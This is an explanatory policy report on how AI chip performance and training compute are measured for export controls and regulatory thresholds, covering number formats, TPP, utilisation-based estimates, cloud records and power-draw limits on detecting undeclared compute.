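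TPP is a theoretical peak, and a real test will run somewhat slower, so a measured speed below the declared peak doesn't establish that the declared peak is correct. To show that a chip is not faster than declared, the lab would have to test it at full load in every format it supports, since an untested format might have the highest score. For a B300-like chip with slowed FP4, testing only BF16 and FP8 would leave out the format whose speed is in question. The lab would also need to know whether NVIDIA had slowed the chip in a way the buyer could reverse. The rule calls for the exporter to explain any changes to a model's specifications since launch, but it doesn't prescribe a test procedure for each number format.

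### The older metric based on 64-bit arithmetic

Before AI became the main concern, export controls on computers targeted scientific and military simulation, and regulators changed how they treated narrow formats more than once. In the 1980s, US controls rated computers by their Processing Data Rate, which NIST, the US standards institute, described as "essentially a bit processing rate". Its successor, Composite Theoretical Performance, also accounted for operations on short numbers.

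By 2006, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered this a mistake. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that cheap, widely available processors had become able to do many short operations at once for multimedia. Counting those operations overstated a system's value for scientific computing by as much as a factor of two. The United States and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, had agreed to switch to a new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP).

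APP counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies their peak rate, in trillions per second, by 0.9 for vector processors, which were used in specialised supercomputers, and by 0.3 for others, to give a score in weighted teraflops. A non-vector processor that does 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second scores 0.3, however fast it is in BF16 or FP4. The control level rose from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 70 by the time of the 2023 rule. Chip makers still have to calculate APP, and AMD (2026) published values for its server processors in April.

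APP is nearly useless for rating AI chips because it counts only operations of 64 bits or more. NVIDIA cut the B300's 64-bit performance to make room for more 4-bit arithmetic, so a chip that is better for AI can have a lower APP. BIS stopped counting shorter operations in 2006 because they had little to do with the computing it wanted to control. It counts them again in TPP because they now make up most of that computing.

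Emulation complicates this division between AI chips and chips for simulation. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits. Software can split these into seven pieces of 8 bits, multiply the pieces on a chip's INT8 units, then shift and add the results, much as a person multiplies long numbers digit by digit. One 64-bit multiplication takes up to 7 × 7 = 49 small ones. A B200 can do 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second. If it spent all of them on these small multiplications, at 49 each time, it could do the equivalent of about 92 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Real software would lose time splitting numbers and adding up the products, though it could skip products too small to affect the answer.

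At a weight of 0.3, those 92 trillion operations would come to about 28 weighted teraflops per chip, so three B200s would pass the level of 70 on emulated arithmetic alone. If APP counts only what the chip's 64-bit circuits can do, it misses this capacity, whereas TPP already counts the INT8 units at their full rate. On the B300, the emulated rate depends heavily on the format used. The chip's INT8 rate of 190 trillion operations per second would support only about 4 trillion emulated operations per second, while emulation through FP8 would give about 23 trillion. An E4M3 number holds only 4 significant bits, so each 64-bit number needs 14 pieces and each multiplication up to 196 products, but the FP8 units are fast enough to more than make up for the extra work.

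### Allowances for a whole shipment

Limits on single chips do little to limit a cluster, because a buyer can connect more chips. Adamson and colleagues estimate that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than a cluster of B300s with the same total peak speed and memory bandwidth. Some US rules therefore add up TPP across chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* lets exporters send advanced chips with up to 26.9 million total processing performance (TPP) per calendar year to a single final recipient without a licence. The limit applies to the ultimate parent company, so a group can't get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries, and shipments from all exporters count towards the same total. The exception doesn't cover China or the other countries under a US arms embargo.

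| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips per year | Their total FP8 rate (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,699 | 3.4 |
| B200 (HGX) | 36,000 | 747 | 3.4 |
| B300 (HGX) | 54,000 | 498 | 2.2 |

A recipient who trains in FP8 gets the same total speed from H100s and B200s but a third less from B300s, because the B300's extra 4-bit speed counts against the allowance whether or not the recipient uses it. In FP4, the 498 B300s and 747 B200s have the same total peak rate of about 6.7 exaFLOP/s, and the H100s have no FP4 mode.

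Exporters probably cannot rely on this allowance today. It comes from a framework that BIS issued in January 2025 to control the worldwide spread of advanced AI models and large chip clusters. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it, but some of the provisions have stayed in the published regulations. In August 2026, CustomsMobile, a site that mirrors those regulations, still carried instructions for exporters whose destination has a "per-country TPP allocation". The instructions tell licence applicants to add up TPP chip by chip, which is still a clear way to total a mixed shipment even if the allowance no longer has any effect.

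### One inventory under several conventions

There is no official score for stocks of installed chips. Analysts often use "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would match the total. Epoch AI reports computing capacity in this unit, as do Adamson and colleagues. The count depends on which performance measure is matched, and the name doesn't specify one. One B300 on an HGX board counts as 2.3 H100s at the dense BF16 or FP8 rate, 3.4 by TPP, and 6.8 if its FP4 rate is compared with the H100's FP8 rate.

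Baker and colleagues (2025) used another convention in their work on verifying international AI agreements, counting dense INT8 operations. Counting only dense operations avoids confusion over sparsity, and INT8 was a good choice for years because several generations of chips supported it and ran it as fast as FP8. But the convention doesn't work for the B300, whose dense INT8 throughput is less than a tenth of an H100's.

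Suppose a company owns 10,000 H100s, 10,000 B200s and 10,000 B300s, with the B200s and B300s in their HGX versions. The next table shows what it could declare. The last column applies the cluster threshold from the revoked Executive Order 14110, which didn't specify a number format.

| Convention | Total (operations per second) | H100-equivalents | Above 10²⁰? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 55,500 | no |
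| Dense INT8 | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ | 33,700 | no |
| Dense FP8 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 55,500 | yes |
| Fastest dense format of each chip | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 123,700 | yes |
| TPP | 1.06 billion TPP | 66,800 | doesn't apply |

The BF16 and FP8 rows give the same number of H100-equivalents because all three chips are twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16. An advantage of counting in equivalents is therefore that the declarer and the verifier can disagree about which of those two formats to use and still agree on the total. Measured against a threshold in operations per second, this company would be under or over it depending on the row.

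Of the five conventions, INT8 gives the fewest equivalents and the fastest-format rule gives the most, almost four times as many. The INT8 figure badly understates what these chips can do for AI, because it gives almost no weight to 10,000 of the newest ones. A workable fix is to count each chip's dense 8-bit operations in either floating-point or integer format, whichever is faster. For this stock, that gives the same result as FP8, and it also works for older chips such as the A100 that have INT8 but no FP8.

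The choice also affects estimates of real production. Adamson and colleagues assume that NVIDIA sold 2.97 million Blackwell chips and 743,000 H100s in its 2025 production year, with an average Blackwell TPP of 42,667. That comes to about 8.7 million H100-equivalents. IFP's later report uses an average FP8 rate of 4,500 trillion operations per second for Blackwell chips, and at that rate the same sales would come to 7.5 million. Dividing the average TPP by four gives an average FP4 rate of about 10,700 trillion, and at that rate the same sales would come to 16.8 million.

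These differences affect policy arguments. Adamson and colleagues estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. That figure is based on TPP. IFP later replaced it with a range, 21 times if Blackwell chips run in FP8 and 49 times if they run in FP4. The gap is wider with FP4 because the Huawei chips and older NVIDIA chips available to China can't compute in 4 bits. IFP expected the actual ratio to fall between the two, since companies would use FP4 for part of their work.

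Comparisons of speed per dollar also depend on the format. At the cloud rental prices IFP collected, an H200 server running FP8 offers 81% as much speed per dollar as a B300 server running FP8, but only 27% as much as a B300 server running FP4. H200 exports will therefore look like nearly current technology to someone who thinks 4-bit arithmetic is rarely useful, but like ageing technology to someone who expects most work to move to 4 bits.

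A verifier can avoid choosing between ratings by asking for the number of chips of each exact model, including whether a B300 is the HGX or the GB300 version. Anyone can then use the datasheets to work out TPP, H100-equivalents or the peak rate in a given format. The chip counts can't be worked out from a total rating. A declaration of 66,800 H100-equivalents could describe the company's 30,000 chips, 66,800 actual H100s or about 19,600 B300s. The B300s' combined FP8 peak would be a fifth lower than that of the company's 30,000 chips.

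## How far can records and formulas check a declared figure?

A verifier with good records can usually estimate a training run's compute to within a factor of two. This is enough to expose a wildly wrong declaration, but not to tell whether a run near the EU threshold crossed it. Of the two standard ways to make the estimate, only the one that starts from the hardware requires the verifier to know the number format. The format matters most when the developer hasn't reported how fast its chips ran. The verifier then has to assume a utilisation, and values typical of 16-bit training are too high for narrower formats.

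### The two formulas

The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate × training time × utilisation

The parameter-based estimate starts from the model:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

| Input | Formula | Depends on format? | Evidence from outside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | hardware | no | cloud bills, inspections |
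| Training time | hardware | no | cloud bills |
| Peak rate | hardware | yes | datasheet |
| Utilisation | hardware | yes | very little |
| Active parameters | parameter | no | the model file, if published |
| Training tokens | parameter | no | very little |

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues used the parameter formula to estimate its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The hardware formula would give the same total for a 68-day run in BF16 at 40% utilisation.

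The parameter formula is accurate if its inputs are. For Llama, a more detailed calculation that includes attention and the 5% of training that used very long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations, so the simple formula is only about 6% too low. The error grows if most of the training uses texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The formula gives too high a figure when a developer freezes part of the model during later training, because a frozen parameter takes four operations per token rather than six.

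The Frontier Model Forum considers the parameter-based method more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulation, because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. The parameter-based method avoids the number-format problem, but it requires details of the model's architecture and the size of its dataset. Developers may treat these as trade secrets, so an outsider may not be able to get them.

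### When the format cancels out

Utilisation is the achieved rate divided by the peak rate, so multiplying it by the same peak gives the achieved rate, whichever format's peak is used. In NVIDIA's throughput test, each chip achieved 1,850 trillion operations per second in NVFP4. A developer could report this as 21% of the B200's FP4 peak or 82% of its BF16 peak, and a verifier who used the matching peak would get 1,850 trillion either way. Using the other format's peak would make the estimate wrong by a factor of four.

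If no utilisation is reported, a verifier has to use a default. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models. The table applies this range to NVIDIA's measured rates for BF16 and NVFP4 and shows each estimate as a multiple of the true figure.

| Actual run | Peak rate assumed | At 20% | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (1,165 trillion) | BF16 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 1.16 |
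| BF16 (1,165 trillion) | FP4 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| NVFP4 (1,850 trillion) | BF16 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| NVFP4 (1,850 trillion) | FP4 | 0.97 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

If a verifier assumes 40% utilisation and wrongly assumes that the NVFP4 run used BF16, the estimate is half the true figure. If the verifier correctly assumes FP4, the estimate is nearly twice the true figure. Knowing the format therefore turns an underestimate into an overestimate that is almost as large. The verifier also needs a utilisation measured in that format, on a similar chip and a similar model. NVIDIA took these measurements while training small models, so they may not suit a much larger run.

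If there is no such measurement, it is safer to multiply the BF16 peak by a BF16 utilisation and then allow for a modest speedup. Without that allowance, the estimate for NVIDIA's NVFP4 run would be 37% too low. Applying NVIDIA's BF16 utilisation of 52% to the FP4 peak would overstate the run's compute by a factor of 2.5.

Outside estimators already have to choose a number format and a utilisation rate. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large distributed runs at 30% to 50%. For ImageGPT, which OpenAI trained for about 2,500 days of chip time on NVIDIA's older V100, Epoch AI assumed FP16 because a major company had trained the model in 2020. At those utilisation rates, this gives 0.8 to 1.4 × 10²² operations. In its database of AI models, Epoch AI uses the documented format if there is one and otherwise defaults to the 16-bit Tensor Core rate on chips that can benefit from it. In 2022,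 Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended a default utilisation of 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, but stressed that they were unsure which rate was best.

To compare computing clusters with the largest training runs, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40% utilisation. Its data on models don't include the training format, so it instead rates each cluster in its fastest format of 32, 16 or 8 bits. If a training run on H100s is 1.33 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, an estimate that assumes a 16-bit format would be 25% too low for the FP8 run, and one that assumes the fastest format would be 50% too high. The 16-bit assumption will be wrong more often if FP8 becomes the standard, which Epoch AI's adoption data suggest could happen by around 2028.

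A factor-of-two discrepancy can also come from how software counts operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers, the tools that measure a program's work, count a multiply-add as one operation, while chip datasheets usually count it as two. A verifier who finds a declared figure half as large as expected could easily blame the number format instead.

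### What it means if the two estimates agree

The best data on how closely the two methods agree come from 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers published enough to calculate both. For these models, Erben and colleagues report that the results differ by an average factor of 1.4 (± 0.68), with an R² of 0.897. They also cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two, even where the estimators had to guess some inputs.

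R² measures how well one estimate predicts the other across models of very different sizes, so it can be high even if the two estimates for the same model are far apart. For example, if the regression used logarithms and the models' compute had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, an R² of 0.897 would still leave a typical error of about a factor of two.

Using the BF16 peak instead of the FP8 peak also changes an estimate by a factor of two. If the 0.68 is a standard deviation, a gap that large is within one standard deviation of the average. A verifier who finds such a gap therefore can't tell whether it comes from using the wrong format or from ordinary disagreement between the methods. Even the average difference exceeds the 30% error that the European Commission's guidelines allow.

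Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This makes false accusations unlikely, since even confusing BF16 with FP4 on a B200 changes the peak by only a factor of four. But it allows substantial under-reporting. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations could declare 9.5 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold, and the gap would still be less than tenfold. They also count a mismatch with the developer's other disclosures as evidence, and suggest asking for a more detailed justification of each estimate. They acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures can't detect fraudulent reporting.

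The two estimates may not be independent. Developers normally calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the number of active parameters, then dividing by the combined peak rate of the chips. Putting that utilisation into the hardware formula cancels out the number of chips and their peak rate, leaving six times active parameters times tokens, which is the parameter-based estimate. If the developer understates its tokens by 30%, both estimates fall by 30% and still agree.

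A better test uses chip-hours from an outside source, such as cloud bills. Dividing the declared operations by the chip time gives the average rate each chip must have achieved. If a developer declares 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in BF16 and is billed for 3 million H100-hours, each chip would have had to do 1,111 trillion operations per second. The H100's BF16 peak is 989 trillion, so either the run used a faster format or one of the figures is wrong. This test catches rates that are too high, but a low rate has many innocent explanations, including slow networks and idle chips.

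Recomputing intermediate results is another explanation, and it can hide a mistake about the format. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. Redoing the whole prediction step once adds a third more operations, so the example's 50% assumes unusually heavy recomputation. NVIDIA measured a speedup of about a third for 8-bit training, so if a developer trains in FP8 and redoes the whole prediction step, the two effects roughly cancel out. A verifier who assumes BF16 and no recomputation would then get about the right total despite being wrong about both.

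When the two estimates differ, Erben and colleagues recommend taking their harmonic mean, which is always closer to the lower one. Suppose a developer trains in FP8, and the parameter formula correctly gives 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. For the hardware formula, the developer mistakenly multiplies its FP8 utilisation by the BF16 peak and gets 0.7 × 10²⁵. The harmonic mean is 0.93 × 10²⁵, so this mistake would put the model below the EU threshold. It would be better to find out why the estimates differ before averaging them.

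### Shared chips and quantised training

Utilisation is harder to interpret when two jobs share a chip. Erben and colleagues explain that GPU monitoring can't separate the utilisation of several processes, so a single reading might combine 16-bit training with 8-bit inference. They advise assuming the smallest format in use and applying its peak rate, although this may overstate the total.

On an H100, the overstatement for the training job is at most a factor of two. It can be larger on newer chips, because the FP4 peak is four times the BF16 peak on a B200 and six times on a B300. If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations in BF16 on B300s that were also serving another model in FP4, this rule could give a figure of 1.8 × 10²⁵.

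The rule can also underestimate compute, because the smallest format is not always the fastest. A B300 does about 190 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 2,250 trillion in BF16. If a BF16 training job shared the chip with an INT8 job, assuming INT8 would make the estimate about 12 times too low. A cautious rule would therefore use the format with the highest peak rate on that chip. As Erben and colleagues say, the problem is probably rare in large training runs because sharing chips complicates memory management. Developers can avoid it by keeping training on separate chips.

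Quantisation during training affects the hardware-based estimate too. Some methods quantise the model heavily in one part of the run and lightly or not at all in another, and Erben and colleagues say the estimate must use the format used in each phase. A single peak rate for the whole run would be wrong unless the developer averaged it over the phases.

Their treatment of BitNet, a design with 1-bit weights that replaces multiplications with simpler operations, is less convincing because it treats a saving in energy as a reduction in the number of operations. They note that BitNet cuts the energy for arithmetic in a 30-billion-parameter model by a factor of about 38, and suggest that the six in the parameter formula could therefore fall to 0.16. But if each multiply-add became a single addition, the six would fall only to three. A model that counts as 10²⁶ operations under the usual formula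 would count as 5 × 10²⁵ with a factor of three and 2.7 × 10²⁴ with a factor of 0.16.

Using 0.16 would also contradict the study's rule that every operation counts equally, whatever its precision. The study's more general advice, to count the operations the chip performs, is sounder and leaves the factor at six for FP8 and FP4.

### What cloud providers' records add

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which keep their own records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these records be used to check developers' compute reports. A provider could estimate a "theoretical" compute budget from the chips and hours it billed, or an "empirical" one from measurements of what the chips did. The table summarises what such records can show about the number format.

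| Record | Do providers have it? | What it shows about format |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type, number and hours | yes, for billing | which formats the chips support |
| Network traffic between servers | some do | nothing directly |
| Core and memory activity | some do | nothing directly |
| Operation counts by format | possible, but unusual | the formats actually used |
| Customer's code and settings | no, they normally can't inspect them | the formats the customer chose |

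Billing records are the most reliable because customers can hardly alter them. A verifier can use them to rule out formats, since a customer who rented only A100s had no FP8 mode to use. They can also show that a small customer stayed below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An H100 running constantly at its FP8 peak would need 1.4 million hours to reach it, so a customer with fewer H100-hours can't have done so in any format. A B200 would need about 310,000 hours in FP4, compared with 1.2 million in BF16.

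Heim and colleagues describe both budgets as upper limits on the size of a run, because some of the work may have gone to other tasks. The theoretical budget is an upper limit only if the provider assumes a high enough peak and utilisation. A provider that assumed 40% of a B200's BF16 peak would calculate 900 trillion operations per second, less than half the rate NVIDIA measured in NVFP4.

Their own example shows how much the result depends on the number format, which they don't state. They say a developer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. At the H100's dense BF16 peak, that many chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so about 38,000 would be enough. At the FP8 peak, they would perform 3.1 × 10²⁶, so about 19,000 would be enough. The closest match is the slower PCIe version of the H100 in BF16, at about 1.2 × 10²⁶, but readers have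 to guess whether the estimate assumes that chip and format.

More detailed measurements don't necessarily reveal the format. For example, a provider could estimate operations from the amount of data moving in and out of a chip's memory, but it would need to know the format to convert bytes into operations, because an 8-bit number takes up half as many bytes as a 16-bit one. Counting operations by format would solve the problem, but Heim and colleagues say that collecting these counts for individual customers is unusual and would need clear terms of service. It is also difficult on "bare metal" servers, where the customer controls all the software. They add that a customer could use non-standard number representations to disguise AI training.

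These records are better at showing what kind of work a customer did. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that used measurements from inside the servers to distinguish AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Real customers' work would be more varied than the test data, and a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. Even with a perfect classifier, the verifier would learn only that the chips were training a model, not which number format they used.

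*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that cloud providers use the hardware formula to report each large customer's operations twice a year. A provider that can't measure utilisation may assume a default. The formula doesn't specify which number format's peak to use, so two providers could report figures that differ by a factor of two for identical H100 rentals. Reporting chip-hours by exact model alongside the operations would fix this with little extra work, since providers already have those records. As of July 2026, US export rules didn't directly regulate access to chips through the cloud.

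Chip-hours are also the better unit for checking that a data centre has no spare capacity for a secret run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests adding up the declared uses of the chips and comparing the total with the chips' capacity. If the verifier measures capacity at the FP8 peak and the declared work ran in BF16, at least half the capacity will seem unaccounted for, even if the chips were always busy. The totals would match if both were measured in chip-hours.

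These records are also not always independent of the developer. Many large developers own their data centres or have close ties to the company that does, so the record keeper may share the developer's interest in a low figure. The EU also faces a legal obstacle, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. They suggest that developers could volunteer their cloud records as proof.

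### What a verifier should ask for

Existing disclosure standards don't reliably cover number format. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose about pretraining, uses indicators for total compute, training time, hardware hours, the type and number of chips, and the cloud provider. A developer could satisfy all of these without stating a format. The indicators also accept figures rounded to one significant digit, so a declared 1 × 10²⁵ could be rounded from any value between 0.95 and 1.5 × 10²⁵.

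Erben and colleagues include numerical precision in the information that a provider should have ready before training starts. Their later list of documents for verification covers cluster specifications, utilisation rates, the estimation method and its assumptions, training duration and the model's architecture, but it doesn't mention precision. A verifier should ask for the following for each phase of training:

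- the exact model and number of chips, and the hours they ran
- the number format of the main multiplications, and which layers used a wider one
- the number of active parameters and training tokens, with discarded stretches listed separately
- the achieved operations per second per chip, and whether this includes recomputation
- the settings file and the original logs with their timestamps

The settings file can be very informative about a run's number format, because in NVIDIA's training software a developer can switch from BF16 to NVFP4 by changing a single setting. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, so logs for every chip would be unmanageable. Averages for each phase would be enough for the formulas.

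The next table shows a hypothetical declaration for a model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on B200s at the speeds NVIDIA measured.

| Phase | Format | Chip-hours | Tokens | Achieved rate (trillion per second) | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVFP4 | 1.4 million | 31.1tn | 1,850 | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | BF16 | 0.4 million | 5.6tn | 1,165 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |

The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold. A verifier who had only the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilisation would get 0.6 × 10²⁵ with the BF16 peak and 2.3 × 10²⁵ with the FP4 peak. With the extra columns, the verifier has a single figure instead of that fourfold range and can check it in two ways.

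These checks wouldn't stop a developer that lied consistently. It could claim that the first phase also ran in BF16, at 1,165 trillion operations per second, and covered only 19.6 trillion tokens. The declared total would fall to 0.75 × 10²⁵, below the threshold, and would still match the cloud provider's bills, the parameter formula and a normal BF16 utilisation. To make this harder, the verifier should require the developer to deposit its settings and logs with a third party during training, along with saved copies of the model from the start and end of each phase.

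## What can power measurements show about how much computation ran?

Power measurements set only a loose limit on how much computation ran, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the numbers being multiplied and the chip's clock speed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson and colleagues, is the fullest study of the problem and uses measurements of NVIDIA's A100. They calculated that a verifier who reads a chip's power and has confirmed the declared format could still miss undeclared work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity in that format. Further checks could lower this figure to 0.059, but the verifier would need to know the clock speed, and no deployable method provides it.

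Power measurements are still attractive as evidence because a verifier can take them with its own meter on the supply cable, rather than relying on logs and settings that the developer can alter. Every operation also uses energy, whether or not the developer declares it.

### From watts to operations

The study models a chip's power as:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

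A chip that uses 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and does 100 trillion operations per second draws 200 watts plus overhead. Overhead is all the power the chip draws for anything other than arithmetic, such as leakage current and cooling.

Baker, a co-author of the study, had earlier suggested with other colleagues that a verifier could estimate the number of operations by measuring the chips' power over time and multiplying it by their energy efficiency. Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), warns that the efficiency is hard to determine because it has a complex relationship with power consumption and other properties of the chip.

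Tests on the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, show that estimates of computation based on power draw can be badly wrong. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) describes running the chip's multiplication instructions continuously on random numbers. The chip reached its 350-watt limit in both FP16 and FP8, but it did 583 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,202 trillion in FP8. When every input was zero, the FP16 rate rose to 688 trillion and the power fell below 200 watts.

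Measuring for longer doesn't remove the ambiguity about how much computation ran. Over a week, the meter gives one energy total, and a small number of high-energy operations can add up to the same total as a large number of low-energy ones.

### The energy cost of an operation

Kimpson and colleagues ran large matrix multiplications on an A100 in 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of input values and two data locations. They worked out how much each factor changed the energy per operation with the others held fixed.

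| Factor | Largest change in energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format (FP32 to INT8) | 13.5-fold |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88-fold |
| Location of the data (on-chip cache or main memory) | 1.04-fold |
| Clock speed and voltage | about 1.5-fold (an estimate, not measured) |

Energy use was highest, at 19.5 pJ per operation, for FP32 with inputs chosen to make as many bits as possible flip between 0 and 1, since flipping bits uses energy. It was lowest, at 0.786 pJ per operation, for INT8 with every input zero. A kilojoule can therefore power anywhere from 51 trillion to 1,270 trillion operations.

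Data location mattered little because a large multiplication reuses each number many times after fetching it. It would probably matter more for work that spends most of its time fetching data. Clock speed matters because chips raise their voltage to run faster, and the energy per operation grows with the square of the voltage. The A100's operator wouldn't let the researchers lock the clock, so they estimated the effect of clock speed from typical voltages.

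Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) independently found, in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, that an A100's power varied by up to 67% when it did the same 64-bit multiplication on different values. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that the version that drew more power was also about 4% slower. Its energy per operation was therefore about 74% higher, not far from the 88% that Kimpson and colleagues measured.

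The 13.5-fold range exaggerates the difference between formats that developers use for training, because FP32 is the only one of the five that doesn't use the A100's Tensor Cores. The H800 results with random numbers compare formats on the same Tensor Cores:

| Format | Operations per joule (trillion) | Energy per operation (pJ) | Operations per joule × bits (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 (counted as 32 bits) | 0.92 | 1.09 | 29 |
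| FP16 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 27 |
| FP8 | 3.43 | 0.29 | 27 |
| INT8 | 3.67 | 0.27 | 29 |

The last column barely changes, so each joule supports nearly the same amount of bit-weighted compute in every format. This makes legal training thresholds harder to check, because they count every operation equally, whatever its format. Even a verifier who knows exactly how much energy the multiplications used must know the format to convert that energy into a number of operations, and mistaking FP8 for FP16 would halve the estimate.

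These tests repeated a single instruction, which uses less energy than a complete program. Full FP16 matrix multiplications on the A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation.

Comparable figures for FP4 are hard to find. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that the GB203, a smaller Blackwell chip than the B200, drew about 46 watts in FP8 and 16.75 watts in FP4. The chip may not have done the same number of operations per second in both tests, so the ratio of energy per operation may differ from the ratio of power.

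Software can also change the number format a chip uses. On NVIDIA's GB200, a user can set an option that replaces each FP32 multiplication with nine BF16 ones. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) found this about 40% more energy-efficient for large matrices. A program written for FP32 could therefore execute nine times as many multiplications as its code specifies and use less energy.

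### How much undeclared work a meter can miss

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of undeclared work that a power reading can't rule out, as a fraction of the chip's capacity. Capacity is the chip's peak rate in the declared format multiplied by the length of the observation. If β is 0.5, the chip could have done undeclared work equal to half its capacity undetected.

The calculation assumes that the declared work really ran, which a power meter can't confirm. The verifier knows only a range for the energy per declared operation and a range for the overhead. An honest operator might have had expensive operations and high overhead, so the verifier can object only if the energy total exceeds that combination. If the declared work was in fact cheap and the overhead low, the difference could have powered something else. Expressed as a share of capacity, this gives an energy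 limit on undeclared work:

energy limit = s × h + b

- h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work used.
- s is the gap between the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, divided by the lowest energy per undeclared operation.
- b is the width of the overhead range in watts, divided by the lowest energy per undeclared operation and by the declared format's peak rate.

Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. The declared work leaves at most 1 − h of the observation period free, and the undeclared work may use a faster format. With γ as the undeclared format's peak rate divided by the declared format's, the time limit is:

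time limit = γ × (1 − h)

The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work brings more uncertainty about its cost. The time limit falls with h. The worst case for the verifier is where they meet, at h = (γ − b) / (s + γ), which gives:

worst-case β = γ × (s + b) / (s + γ)

For the A100, the declared work is in FP16, at 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. The undeclared work that uses the least energy per operation is INT8 multiplication of zeros, at 0.51 pJ. This is lower than the earlier 0.786 pJ because it excludes the overhead, which the chip draws anyway. The overhead ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts, and the researchers widened this range to between 59.8 and 101.0 watts to allow for errors in the reading.

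- s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14
- b = 41.2 watts / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26
- γ = 624 trillion / 312 trillion = 2

The worst case is therefore 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16, when the declared work uses 42% of capacity.

The same result can be stated in watts. At 42% of capacity, the declared work averages 131 trillion operations per second and takes between 144 and 287 watts. With overhead, any average between 204 and 388 watts is consistent with an honest declaration. The difference of 184 watts could power 361 trillion INT8 operations per second, which is 1.16 times the FP16 peak of 312 trillion. The chip also has just enough time to run them, because the remaining 58% of its capacity allows 362 trillion INT8 operations per second.

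A value above 1 is possible because the chip does INT8 operations twice as fast as FP16 ones. The formula is deliberately pessimistic, since it combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive undeclared work, and nobody has shown that one workload can have all three. Experiments on an A100 showed that the true worst case is at least 0.41, so it lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

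Achieving even the 1.16 takes more than a meter, because the verifier must also confirm the declared format, which is the hardest part of checking a low-precision run.

### Faster formats and the 16-bit assumption

The A100 result doesn't cover FP8 or FP4, which the chip doesn't support. The B200 supports both, and its peak rate in FP4 is four times its peak rate in BF16. In *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025) measured this gap in practice for simple multiplications, with BF16, FP8 and FP4 speeds in a ratio of almost exactly 1 to 2 to 4.

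Raising γ from 2 to 4 and keeping the A100's energy figures gives a worst case of 4 × 2.40 / 6.14, or about 1.56. This is an illustration, since nobody has measured the B200's s and b. If a 4-bit operation also took half as much energy as an 8-bit one, s and b would double along with γ, and β would double to 2.3. Both figures include operations on zeros, which compute nothing useful.

Kimpson and colleagues also give a lower figure, 0.66, for undeclared work that is known to run in 16 bits. In that case γ is 1, and the lowest energy per undeclared operation rises from 0.51 to 0.76 pJ. They call the assumption reasonable because someone secretly training a frontier model would very probably use FP16 or BF16, and they don't consider pretraining in INT8 viable.

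The assumption is fair for an A100, whose only faster format for this purpose is INT8. It doesn't hold for newer chips, because developers have already pretrained large models in FP8 and NVFP4. A verifier shouldn't apply the 0.66 figure to H100s or B200s.

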